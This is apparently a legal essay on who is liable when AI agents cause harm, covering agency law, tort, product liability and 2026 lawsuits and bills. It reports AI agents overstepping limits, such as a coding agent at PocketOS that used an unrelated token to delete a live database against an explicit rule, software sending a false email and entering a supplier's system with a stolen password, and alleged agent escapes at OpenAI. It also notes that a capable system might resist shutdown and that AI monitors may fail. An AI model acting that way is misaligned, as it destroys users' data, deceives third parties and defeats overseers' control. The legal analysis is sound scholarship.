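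Courts have long had to decide which employer is liable when one lends a worker to another. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor that was loading a ship. The operator lowered a load too soon and injured one of the contractor's workers. The contractor's men signaled to the operator when to raise and lower the loads, but the US Supreme Court still held Standard Oil liable. It reasoned that the signals were information he needed for the job, not orders from a new employer.

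The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mersey Docks* (1946), where a harbor authority had hired out a crane with its driver. The hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the controls. The driver testified, "I take no orders from anybody". The authority remained liable because it had not shown that control over how he worked had passed to the hirer.

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement adds a reason for looking at control, which is that liability should fall on the employer better placed to prevent the injury. That is usually the one with the right to control the conduct that caused it. Courts can sometimes hold more than one employer liable. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant crawled through a duct and broke a sprinkler pipe, which flooded a factory. One company had supplied him and another was supervising the work. The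 English Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable, in equal shares, because both had been entitled to stop him.

This is the most useful of the older doctrines for AI agents, because it looks at who controlled the particular act. The vendor resembles the company that lends out the crane and driver, and the hotel resembles the hirer. The hotel decides what the software should buy, but the vendor has more control over how it bargains. For the false email, the result would depend on what the instructions and settings show:

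| What the evidence shows | Who probably answers for the email |
|---|---|
| The vendor's hidden instructions encouraged the tactic, and the hotel could not see or change them | The vendor |
| The hotel told the software to put pressure on the mill through its customers | The hotel |
| The vendor encouraged the tactic, and the hotel saw an earlier email like it and did nothing | Both, if the court allows shared liability |
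| No instruction encouraged it, and the tendency came from the developer's training | The hotel, the vendor or both, depending on who could have restricted the software's emails |

The comparison is weakest for the developer, in the last row. The developer may have had the best chance to prevent the lie, but it had no right to direct this negotiation and probably didn't know it was happening. Borrowed-employee law gives the mill little help against the developer, so the mill would have to claim that the model was defective.

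The doctrine also burdens the mill, which has to find out who controlled what before it knows whom to sue. A few witnesses could explain who gave a crane driver orders, but here the evidence is in the vendor's hidden instructions and the hotel's settings. A court could reduce this burden by presuming that the hotel is liable, since its name was on the email, unless the hotel proves that the vendor had control.

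### Joint principals and subagents

The Restatement lets two or more people appoint the same agent for the same matter, as when two hotels send one buyer to a linen auction. All of them are principals if the agent is acting for each of them, but giving the agent instructions isn't enough. A vendor that deploys an AI buying agent would be a plausible joint principal if it pooled orders from 40 hotels, bargained for a volume discount and kept part of the saving. A vendor that only collects a monthly fee is not a plausible joint principal, and neither is a developer that charges for each use of its model.

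An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent to do part of the job, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the vendor has agreed to handle the hotel's purchasing and hires a specialist firm to deal with foreign mills. The firm is a subagent. A contract it makes within its authority binds the hotel, and the vendor must answer to the hotel if the firm does the job badly.

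A subagent takes on part of the hotel's task, so the developer, which only supplies the means of doing it, is not one. The vendor relies on the developer's model to do the work, but the developer has not agreed to buy linen for anyone. It sells the vendor a general service, much as a telephone company does to a purchasing agent who calls suppliers all day.

### When one AI agent hires another

AI agents increasingly divide work among themselves, which can make the chain of responsibility look longer than it is. If the linen software starts five copies of itself to compare prices, it adds no new party, because the copies are as much the hotel's software as the original. In the systems that Gabison and Xian describe, a coordinating agent passes tasks to teams of other agents, and the same reasoning applies as long as one company runs them all.

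The legal position changes when the second agent belongs to someone else. Suppose the linen software orders $4,000 worth of towels and arranges delivery that night through a freight company's AI agent. That agent uses a third company's agent to find a driver, and the driver hits a cyclist.

If all three agents were people, the first would have appointed a subagent, who would have appointed another. Each would be responsible to the hotel for the person she had appointed. Software can't take on that responsibility, so if a court treated each program as a subagent, no one in the chain would be responsible for anyone else. The court could avoid this by treating the company that uses each program as the agent in its place. The hotel hired the freight company, which hired the third company. Those are ordinary commercial relationships, even though no human arranged them.

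The cyclist would sue the driver's employer first. The freight company would be liable too if it had enough control over the driver. The hotel probably would not be liable, because a freight company is normally an independent contractor.

The hotel might still be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian suggest that a principal who picks an unsuitable AI agent faces a claim for negligent selection, but that negligent supervision is the better claim when that agent then picks other agents. That is sensible, because nobody at the hotel chose the freight company. The hotel let its software hire any carrier, when it could have limited the software to an approved list.

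Authority is a separate problem. A purchasing manager told to keep the linen closet full can hire a courier, but she can't hand the whole job to a stranger. The linen software's implied authority should have the same limit, so it could book a delivery but not give another company's agent the hotel's ordering account. The software can also fail to pass on the hotel's spending limit. If it tells the freight company's agent to deliver "whatever it costs", the freight company has no reason to know that the hotel set any limit. The hotel would probably have to pay an ordinary charge for urgent delivery, since the message came from its own system.

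### What the companies can settle by contract

The hotel, the vendor and the developer could avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who pays. Gabison and Xian recommend such contracts, partly because providers can't anticipate how customers will use their agents and don't want to take on a risk they can't measure. They rely on the Coase theorem, the economic idea that parties who can bargain easily will allocate a risk efficiently once the law makes their rights clear. That reasoning doesn't cover the mill, which can't bargain with a vendor it has never heard of, or the cyclist, who has no one to bargain with.

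The contract between the hotel and the vendor can decide who finally bears the loss. Suppose a court holds them jointly liable for the mill's $60,000, so that the mill can collect the full amount from either. The vendor's standard terms limit what it owes the hotel to one year's fees, or $6,000. If the mill collects from the hotel, the hotel can recover only $6,000 from the vendor and bears the other $54,000. If the terms required the vendor to cover all losses caused by its hidden instructions, the hotel could recover the full $60,000, provided the vendor had the money.

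The mill's right to $60,000 is the same either way, because it never agreed to the limit. The companies also can't determine who is liable to the mill by labeling their relationship. In *Mersey Docks*, the terms of hire described the crane driver as the hirer's employee, but the House of Lords held that this could not determine who was liable to the injured man. Similarly, under the Restatement, a clause stating that the vendor is not the hotel's agent doesn't settle whether it is.

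The contract can still be useful evidence for the mill. If it lets only the vendor change the negotiating instructions, that supports the claim that the vendor controlled the negotiation. The contract may also require the vendor to carry insurance or keep logs for two years, and an outsider may benefit from either.

The mill can protect itself better through its contract terms for online accounts, which could make the hotel responsible for everything its software does in dealing with the mill, including statements to the mill's other customers. Courts would ordinarily enforce such a term between businesses, and the mill would not have to find out who wrote the instruction about leverage. The three hotels that received the false email have no such contract. If one of them canceled its order and paid more for sheets elsewhere, it would still have to work out whether to sue the hotel that used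 the software, the vendor or both.

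## When an AI agent harms the party it works for

An AI agent can also harm the hotel that uses it. It might overpay for sheets, delete the guest records or tell a supplier the most the hotel is willing to pay. If the purchasing manager did any of this, the hotel could usually sue her, because a legal agent owes duties to her principal beyond those in her contract.

### Duties that software cannot owe

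Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, the manager owes the hotel loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. Loyalty rules out helping the mill bargain against the hotel or taking secret commissions, even if the hotel gets a fair price. Obedience includes staying within her authority. Care means working as competently and diligently as purchasing managers normally do, and using any special expertise she has. Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to tell the hotel what it would want to know, including any breach of her other duties.

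Software can't owe any of these duties, because it is not a person. A disloyal manager must hand over her secret profit, and a careless or disobedient one may owe damages, but software has no profits to hand over and no assets to pay damages with. The duty to disclose also depends on what the agent knows or should know, which is as hard to establish for a language model here as in the law of mistake.

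The hotel therefore needs to find a person or company that owes the duties instead. The head of housekeeping owes them as an employee, so she may be in breach if she ignored a warning that the software was overspending. But she is liable only for her own conduct, and she didn't choose the supplier.

The vendor is a more promising candidate. If it agreed to do the hotel's purchasing under the hotel's direction, it is a legal agent and owes all these duties itself, whatever software it uses. If it only sold the hotel a program, it may put its own interests first, as a shop may recommend whichever mattress earns it most. Its duties then come mainly from a contract that it probably wrote. A vendor that hosts the software and picks suppliers with its customers' money looks more like a purchasing broker than a shop, which is a good reason to treat it as a legal agent. The developer shares control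 of the software, but it is a weak candidate because it never agreed to act for the hotel.

### Kolt's use of agency law

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the duties of human agents to work out what can go wrong between an AI agent and its user. He calls agency law an "analytic lens" and does not argue that it applies to AI agents. He combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies the costs of delegating work to someone who may have different aims. His main example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000.

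The user has less information than the agent both before and after it does the job. Beforehand, he can't easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop. Afterwards, he can see the profit but not necessarily the dubious practices that produced it. The hotel can see what it paid for linen, but not whether its software passed over a cheaper supplier. A duty of disclosure would help, but Kolt points out that how to find out what a model "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is still an open scientific question.

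The instruction also leaves the agent wide discretion, since it doesn't specify what to sell, to whom or how. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask for clarification more often.

On loyalty, he finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. He is more immediately concerned that profit-making companies build them. For example, an agent might use a customer's confidential information to train new models, and the customer might never learn of the conflict of interest. One remedy he discusses is to presume that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. This would put the burden of proof on the side that has the records, but a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any action.

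Employers usually handle such problems with pay, monitoring and sanctions. Kolt argues that these work poorly on AI agents:

- **Pay.** A bonus doesn't motivate software that is indifferent to money. Training it to care about its own money would create the very conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty is meant to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus doesn't cure.
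- **Monitoring.** People can't check thousands of rapid decisions without giving up the time they saved by delegating. They may also be unable to judge a system that does the job better than they could. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it could fail in the same ways.
- **Sanctions.** Since fines and disgrace don't deter software, the main sanction left is switching it off. That may be expensive for a business that depends on it, and a capable system might resist.

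These arguments are convincing about the software but less so about the companies behind it. The hotel can't offer its software a bonus, but it could pay the vendor a share of the savings instead of a flat fee. The vendor also has customers and a reputation to lose.

Kolt proposes to govern AI agents by three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users'. Visibility would come from labels that identify AI agents, logs of what they do, and more access for outside auditors. Under the liability principle, the law would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to each one's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for repairing it.

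Visibility would help the hotel most, because the hotel can hardly prove disloyalty without a record of the offers its software rejected. Inclusivity would benefit suppliers if it kept purchasing software from giving them false information, but it is riskier because a vendor could favor suppliers that pay it and claim to be promoting sustainable sourcing. Kolt sees a drawback in borrowing agency law's standard of care. Because that standard rises with an agent's special skills, large developers might avoid making specialized agents and leave them to smaller companies that would build them less safely.

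### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave his account the next day:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which companies use for testing.
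2. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do so, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.
4. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds the live data was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

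The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026) reported on April 30 that PocketOS had its data back. Its lasting loss was therefore probably the cost of the disruption.

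When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. It would be a damaging admission from a human contractor, but with a model, the rules and the record of the command are better evidence than its explanation.

If a freelance engineer had done the same thing, PocketOS would have had strong claims against him for breach of contract and of the duties of obedience and care. He would have broken an explicit rule, used a token for a purpose nobody had approved, and run an irreversible command without reading the host's documentation. The duty of loyalty would not be an issue, because he would have gained nothing.

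The engineer would reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where he could find it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* similarly criticizes PocketOS for letting the agent work with access to live systems. These arguments could reduce the damages but probably wouldn't defeat the claim. A more practical problem is that a freelancer might not be able to pay.

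### What PocketOS could claim from its suppliers

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has more money than a freelancer, but its contracts put most of the risk on the customer. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, include these limits:

- A customer who lets Cursor run code without review assumes all the risks, including data loss.
- Anysphere gives no warranties.
- It does not pay for lost profits.
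- Its total liability is at most $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater.

If these terms applied and PocketOS had been paying $500 a month, it could recover at most $3,000. Some of the wording may be newer than the incident, but *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reported that in June 2025 users already bore all the risks of the AI's suggestions.

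PocketOS would have a better argument under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers. The agreement has the same clause about running code without review, but in it Anysphere also promises that the service will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation". Crane quotes documentation describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. PocketOS could argue that the guardrails failed and that Anysphere broke its promise.

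Anysphere would answer that "can stop" doesn't mean "will always stop", and that the customer specifically accepted the risk of data loss. Anysphere probably has the better case unless the guardrails hardly worked. Many American courts refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of fraud or gross negligence, but one failure of a safety feature is weak evidence of either.

PocketOS could argue against Railway that the token had unlimited powers and that copies stored beside the original were not really backups. Railway's chief executive publicly replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which supports the argument that something was wrong with its system. But Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the command used PocketOS's valid token. Any liability limits in Railway's contract would also matter.

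Anthropic is further removed from PocketOS, because PocketOS used its model through Cursor. Anysphere's business contract also disclaims warranties on behalf of the companies that supply its AI models. To sue Anthropic, PocketOS would probably need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract.

PocketOS would have had a good claim against a person, though that person might not have been able to pay. The companies it could try to sue probably can pay, but its claims against them are doubtful. Its customers can still hold it to whatever it promised them, and it bears any of that cost it can't pass on.

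### A $900 preference

PocketOS lost its data through something like carelessness, but disloyalty is harder to notice. Suppose the hotel tells its linen software to buy towels at the best price. The mill charges $10 per towel. A rival charges $10.75 for the same towels and pays the software's vendor a 5% commission, which the vendor has not disclosed to the hotel. The vendor's hidden instructions rank commission-paying suppliers first. Over three months, the software buys 1,200 towels from the rival for $12,900. The mill would have charged $12,000, so the hotel has lost $900, while the vendor has earned $645 in commission.

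If the purchasing manager had secretly taken that commission, the hotel could generally recover both its loss and her profit under American law, or $1,545. Making her give up the profit removes the temptation to be disloyal even when the principal would lose little. With software, the result depends on what the vendor agreed to do:

| Who received the commission | What the hotel could probably recover |
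|---|---|
| The purchasing manager, secretly | $1,545 |
| The vendor, secretly, while acting as the hotel's legal agent | $1,545 |
| The vendor, as a seller that promised its software would find the lowest price | $900, subject to any limit in the contract |
| The vendor, as a seller that made no promise or false statement about price or commissions | Nothing |
| The vendor, as a legal agent, with the hotel's informed consent | Nothing |

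A vendor in the second row would argue that it belongs in the last row because of a clause such as "we may receive payments from partners". Under the Restatement, an agent who wants the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must act in good faith and disclose the important facts. The clause doesn't tell the hotel that commissions affect which supplier the software chooses, so it shouldn't be enough to establish consent.

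The preference might also be accidental. Perhaps the rival's catalog was easier for the software to read, and the vendor collected the commission without steering the choice. A vendor that was only a seller would then have done little wrong, but one that was a legal agent would still have to hand over the $645, because the duty of loyalty forbids secret commissions even if they don't influence the choice.

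Few hotels would hire a lawyer to recover $900. But if the vendor treated 1,000 hotels the same way, they would have lost $900,000 in total. A regulator could pursue such a case more easily than any one hotel could.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed putting a regulator in charge of such cases. In June he released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let people send AI agents to large online platforms on their behalf if the agents meet certain duties. These include "a duty of loyalty to their user", according to his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*.

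The draft prohibits an agent from managing a user's affairs in ways that benefit the agent "to the detriment of the user", cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can request. It can't pass its authority to another company's AI without the user's express permission. These duties closely resemble those of a human agent, except that a human agent must volunteer bad news as well as produce records on request.

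The draft places the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. The company that provides the agent must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies. A "pattern or practice" of violations also counts against the provider when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law or decides whether to remove the company from its register. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as effectively imposing the duties on providers. Only that reading makes practical sense, but the draft would be clearer if it named the provider as the party that owes the duties.

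The wording also fits the commission example awkwardly, because the rival's $645 benefits the vendor rather than the software. The vendor could argue that the ban on self-dealing doesn't apply. It would still have trouble with the other prohibitions, since a hotel that asks for the best price doesn't expect to pay $900 extra. Terms of service couldn't waive or limit the duties, so the clause about payments from partners wouldn't help the vendor.

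The bill would cover only some of the hotel's purchases. The draft applies to consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, which could include a large online marketplace but not the mill's own website. It seems to protect business customers, because Warner's summary refers to both individuals and businesses. A hotel that ran its own agent would count as the agent's provider, so the hotel itself would be responsible for the agent's loyalty to it. The bill would almost certainly not cover the PocketOS incident, because a hosting company such as Railway is unlikely to have more than 50 million American customers.

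The FTC would enforce the duties like its rules against unfair and deceptive practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. It can also ask courts to order refunds when a company breaks such rules, so the hotel might eventually recover its $900 without suing.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate record. There has been no sign of further action since, and the committee could still change the text. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. Even if the bill passed, a hotel whose software had simply made an expensive mistake might still have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on tort law.

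## Claims that do not depend on agency law

Someone harmed by an AI agent can sue the hotel, the vendor or the developer for what that company itself did wrong, without showing that the software was anyone's agent or employee. Such claims cover much of the physical harm that employer liability misses, but they are weaker when the victim has lost only money.

### Negligence

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her harm as a result. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

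The guest scalded by the hotel's boiler software could argue that the hotel was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the software. For example, the hotel may have bought it without asking about earlier accidents, raised the maximum temperature, or ignored a month of alarms. Any one of these failures is enough if it caused the injury. If the hotel never read the software's error reports, but the reports showed nothing unusual before the accident, that carelessness did not cause the injury.

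Careless choice of software is often the hardest of these to connect to the accident. Suppose the hotel's software would scald five guests in a century and a rival product would scald three. The rival would have prevented only two of the five accidents, so an injured guest can't show that it would probably have prevented hers. Careless configuration is easier to prove, because the settings show what the hotel changed and an engineer can explain what a lower temperature limit would have done.

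She could also sue the vendor for poor testing or the developer for careless training. Either company might blame the hotel's settings, but that argument is weak if that company could have foreseen that customers would choose dangerous settings.

### Product liability

A claim in product liability concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its user. The American Law Institute's Restatement on the subject recognizes three kinds of defect:

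- A **manufacturing defect** means that the product departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A **design defect** means that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.
- A **warning defect** means that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

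The guest must also prove that the defect caused her injury. Her claim would be against the vendor and perhaps the developer, since the hotel only used the software. A design claim looks promising, because the vendor could have built in a temperature limit that the software cannot override. She would find it much harder to show that the developer should have trained the model differently. The developer is also only a component supplier. Under the Restatement, it is liable if the model itself was defective, or if the developer took a substantial part in integrating the model into the vendor's product and that integration made the product defective.

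For a product liability claim to succeed, a court must first accept that software is a product, which traditionally meant a physical object. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court reasoned that the app could be a product because the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. Boiler software should be an easier case because it doesn't express ideas.

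### Losses that are only money

American courts generally don't allow recovery in negligence or product liability for purely financial loss, although there are exceptions, such as for careless false statements made to someone who relies on them. The mill lost $60,000 in orders after the linen software sent a false email about a fire test, but it suffered no injury or property damage, and it was the mill's customers who relied on the email.

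A different tort, injurious falsehood, covers lies that damage a business. But the mill would ordinarily have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so intent is a problem here too. If a purchasing manager had written the email, the mill could have relied on her knowledge and held the hotel liable as her employer. With software, the mill has no equally good substitute for her knowledge unless someone at the hotel or the vendor had the necessary knowledge. Most of the harm a purchasing agent can do is financial, like this, so direct claims cover less of what agency law misses for the linen software than for the boilers.

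### Herbosch's case for ordinary tort law

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks the gap in existing law is smaller than most scholars assume. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he criticizes "technological exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unusual that it needs its own liability law. He considers which rules would give developers and deployers the right incentives, then compares existing tort law with those rules. He concludes that AI mostly resembles traditional products. The distinct problems arise with highly complex systems, and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who would pay for the accidents. He recommends "targeted, nuanced refinements" for these cases.

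A common objection is that nobody can prove what caused an unpredictable system's mistake. Herbosch answers that courts face similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where a patient might have died even with good treatment. Some American courts let such a patient recover for a lost chance of survival. If a court extended that approach to the hotel's careless choice of software, the guest could recover for the 40% chance that the rival product would have prevented her loss. On a loss of $100,000, she would receive $40,000 instead of nothing. Many courts limit this doctrine to medical cases, so applying it to software would be a modest extension of the law.

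Herbosch also argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. The claimant would then not have to propose a better design or prove carelessness. But the category fits awkwardly, because a typical manufacturing defect affects one item in a batch, while bad data affects every copy of a model. A developer could reply that the model is exactly what it designed, and a court would need evidence of what data the developer had meant to use.

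The best reply to Herbosch is that the doctrines can be stretched to cover AI agents but may not work well in practice. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that existing law would function well in some respects. But it warned that courts may respond slowly, because they can decide only the cases brought to them, and that AI could lead to inconsistent decisions, penalize the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated. For example, the guest's $40,000 claim would not be worth bringing if the expert evidence cost $100,000.

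Herbosch is more convincing about physical injuries that an obvious safeguard could have prevented than about financial losses. He points out that only a small fraction of AI applications involve physical harm. That makes a broad analysis like his more useful, but it is also worrying, because tort law protects people best against physical harm. His article covers only systems that perform "specific, targeted tasks", which fits the boiler software better than current general-purpose agents.

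### California's ban on the autonomy defense

California's AB 316, which might block a frolic defense, took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt* thought Air Canada was making about its chatbot.

The statute bars the defense that the software acted autonomously, but it doesn't create a claim, so the guest must still prove negligence. If the hotel chose good software, installed the valve and alarm, and checked the logs, she loses because she can't prove carelessness, and the hotel never has to mention the software's autonomy. If the hotel had instead raised the temperature limit, she could prove carelessness, and the hotel could not escape liability by saying that the software decided to heat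 the water.

The statute expressly keeps the defendant's other defenses, including evidence about:

- causation, for example that a broken mixing tap would have scalded the guest anyway;
- foreseeability, for example that no reasonable hotel would have expected this kind of accident;
- the comparative fault of others, for example that the vendor sent out a faulty update.

Defendants may not argue that the software acted on its own, but they may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. These defenses sound much the same and will be hard to tell apart. A court could distinguish them by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, a hotel can foresee that boiler software may overheat water, even if the reason it does so on a particular night surprises everyone.

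### Public nuisance

Public nuisance protects rights the public shares, such as the right to use a road or a river. In California, the government must show that the defendant knowingly created or helped create a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with such a right and affects a considerable number of people. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger. A private claimant must show that it suffered a different kind of harm from the public's.

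Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law covers companies' products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable for its opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it. That objection is weaker when a developer still controls its software at the time it causes harm.

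### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites, on its first page, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That last allegation matters for the nuisance claim, because repeated losses of control look more like a continuing condition than a single attack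 that is over.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

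Four nonprofit groups had filed a broader suit in the same court four days earlier. They want to block five companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It alleges that they know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems" and continue anyway. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

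The theories stated in these complaints don't rely on vicarious liability. The state describes the intrusion as "OpenAI's attack" and blames the company's decisions about testing and monitoring. The nonprofits likewise accuse the developers of their own unfair practices. Neither has to show that the software committed a tort. Ordinary agency law still applies, since OpenAI made its decisions through human employees. Intent could become an issue again if the state or the nonprofits used the federal hacking statute to support a claim under the ban on "unlawful" practices, because they would then have to show that a company had violated that statute.

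Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property, which could be a problem for the nonprofits. They could cite a 2023 decision in which California's Supreme Court let an organization sue because it had spent staff time responding to the practice it opposed. The law doesn't provide damages, so the suits aren't designed to compensate a company like Hugging Face for its losses, though they may change how developers work. The state can collect civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be only $200,000 if the violations were the eighty losses of control, but it could be far higher if each misled customer counted as a violation.

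Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, uses more of the ordinary tort claims. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two claims for negligence, two for product liability, one for public nuisance and five for deception or unfair practices. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for his own allegedly reckless conduct, so even that claim is for direct liability.

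### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to make developers pay, which differ mainly in how much fault the victim must prove.

**The Hawley–Murphy bill.** On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims.

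The bill would close much of the gap in the hacking statute for developers. When the linen software used a stolen password to enter the mill's stock system, nobody may have intended the intrusion, but the mill could argue that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Most capable coding models can hack to some degree, so the dispute would usually be about the safeguards. The test for operators would help the mill less, because a hotel that had never seen its software break into anything would lack the required knowledge. The bill is harsh in that it could make a developer's failure to take reasonable care a crime.

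**The CLAIM Act.** Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

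Such a rule would cover the accidents that remain after everyone has been careful. In the boiler example, those cost the guests an expected $1,000 a year. But the hotel, not the developer, decides whether to install the valve and alarm, which prevent another $4,000 in expected losses. If the developer had to pay for every accident, it would need to recover money from careless customers or require the safeguards in its contracts. That might be difficult for a developer that sells through a vendor to thousands of hotels.

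Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced the **AI LEAD Act** in 2025 to apply product liability law to AI. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill's text (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*) covers harm to businesses as well as consumers and has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". That could matter to a customer like PocketOS, whose contracts left it with most of its loss.

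Deployers would be liable mainly for modifying a system without permission or misusing it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could otherwise ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. This would protect a small hotel from paying for a defect it could not have found. But if the guest also lost her ordinary negligence claim against the hotel, the hotel would have little reason to spend $2,000 a year on the valve and alarm.

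Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Hawley was still calling for product liability standards a year after introducing the AI LEAD Act. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would treat AI as a product. Some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognized risk management practices.

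### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

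The directive also makes a defect and its causal link to the damage easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. These rules answer much of the practical objection to Herbosch. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defense in some cases.

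The directive compensates only individuals. It covers injury, damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes at all. A scalded guest could use it against the maker of the boiler software, but the mill couldn't, nor could a company like PocketOS that lost its business records. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such losses by making fault easier to prove under national law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

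| Law or proposal | Who would pay | What the victim must show | Scalded guest | Mill whose stock system the software entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operator or developer | The operator's knowledge, or the developer's inadequate safeguards | Not covered | Covered |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | That the developer's agent caused the harm | Probably covered | Probably covered |
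| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or a deployer that modified or misused the system | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise | Covered | Possibly covered |
| EU directive | Manufacturer | A defect that caused the damage | Covered | Not covered |

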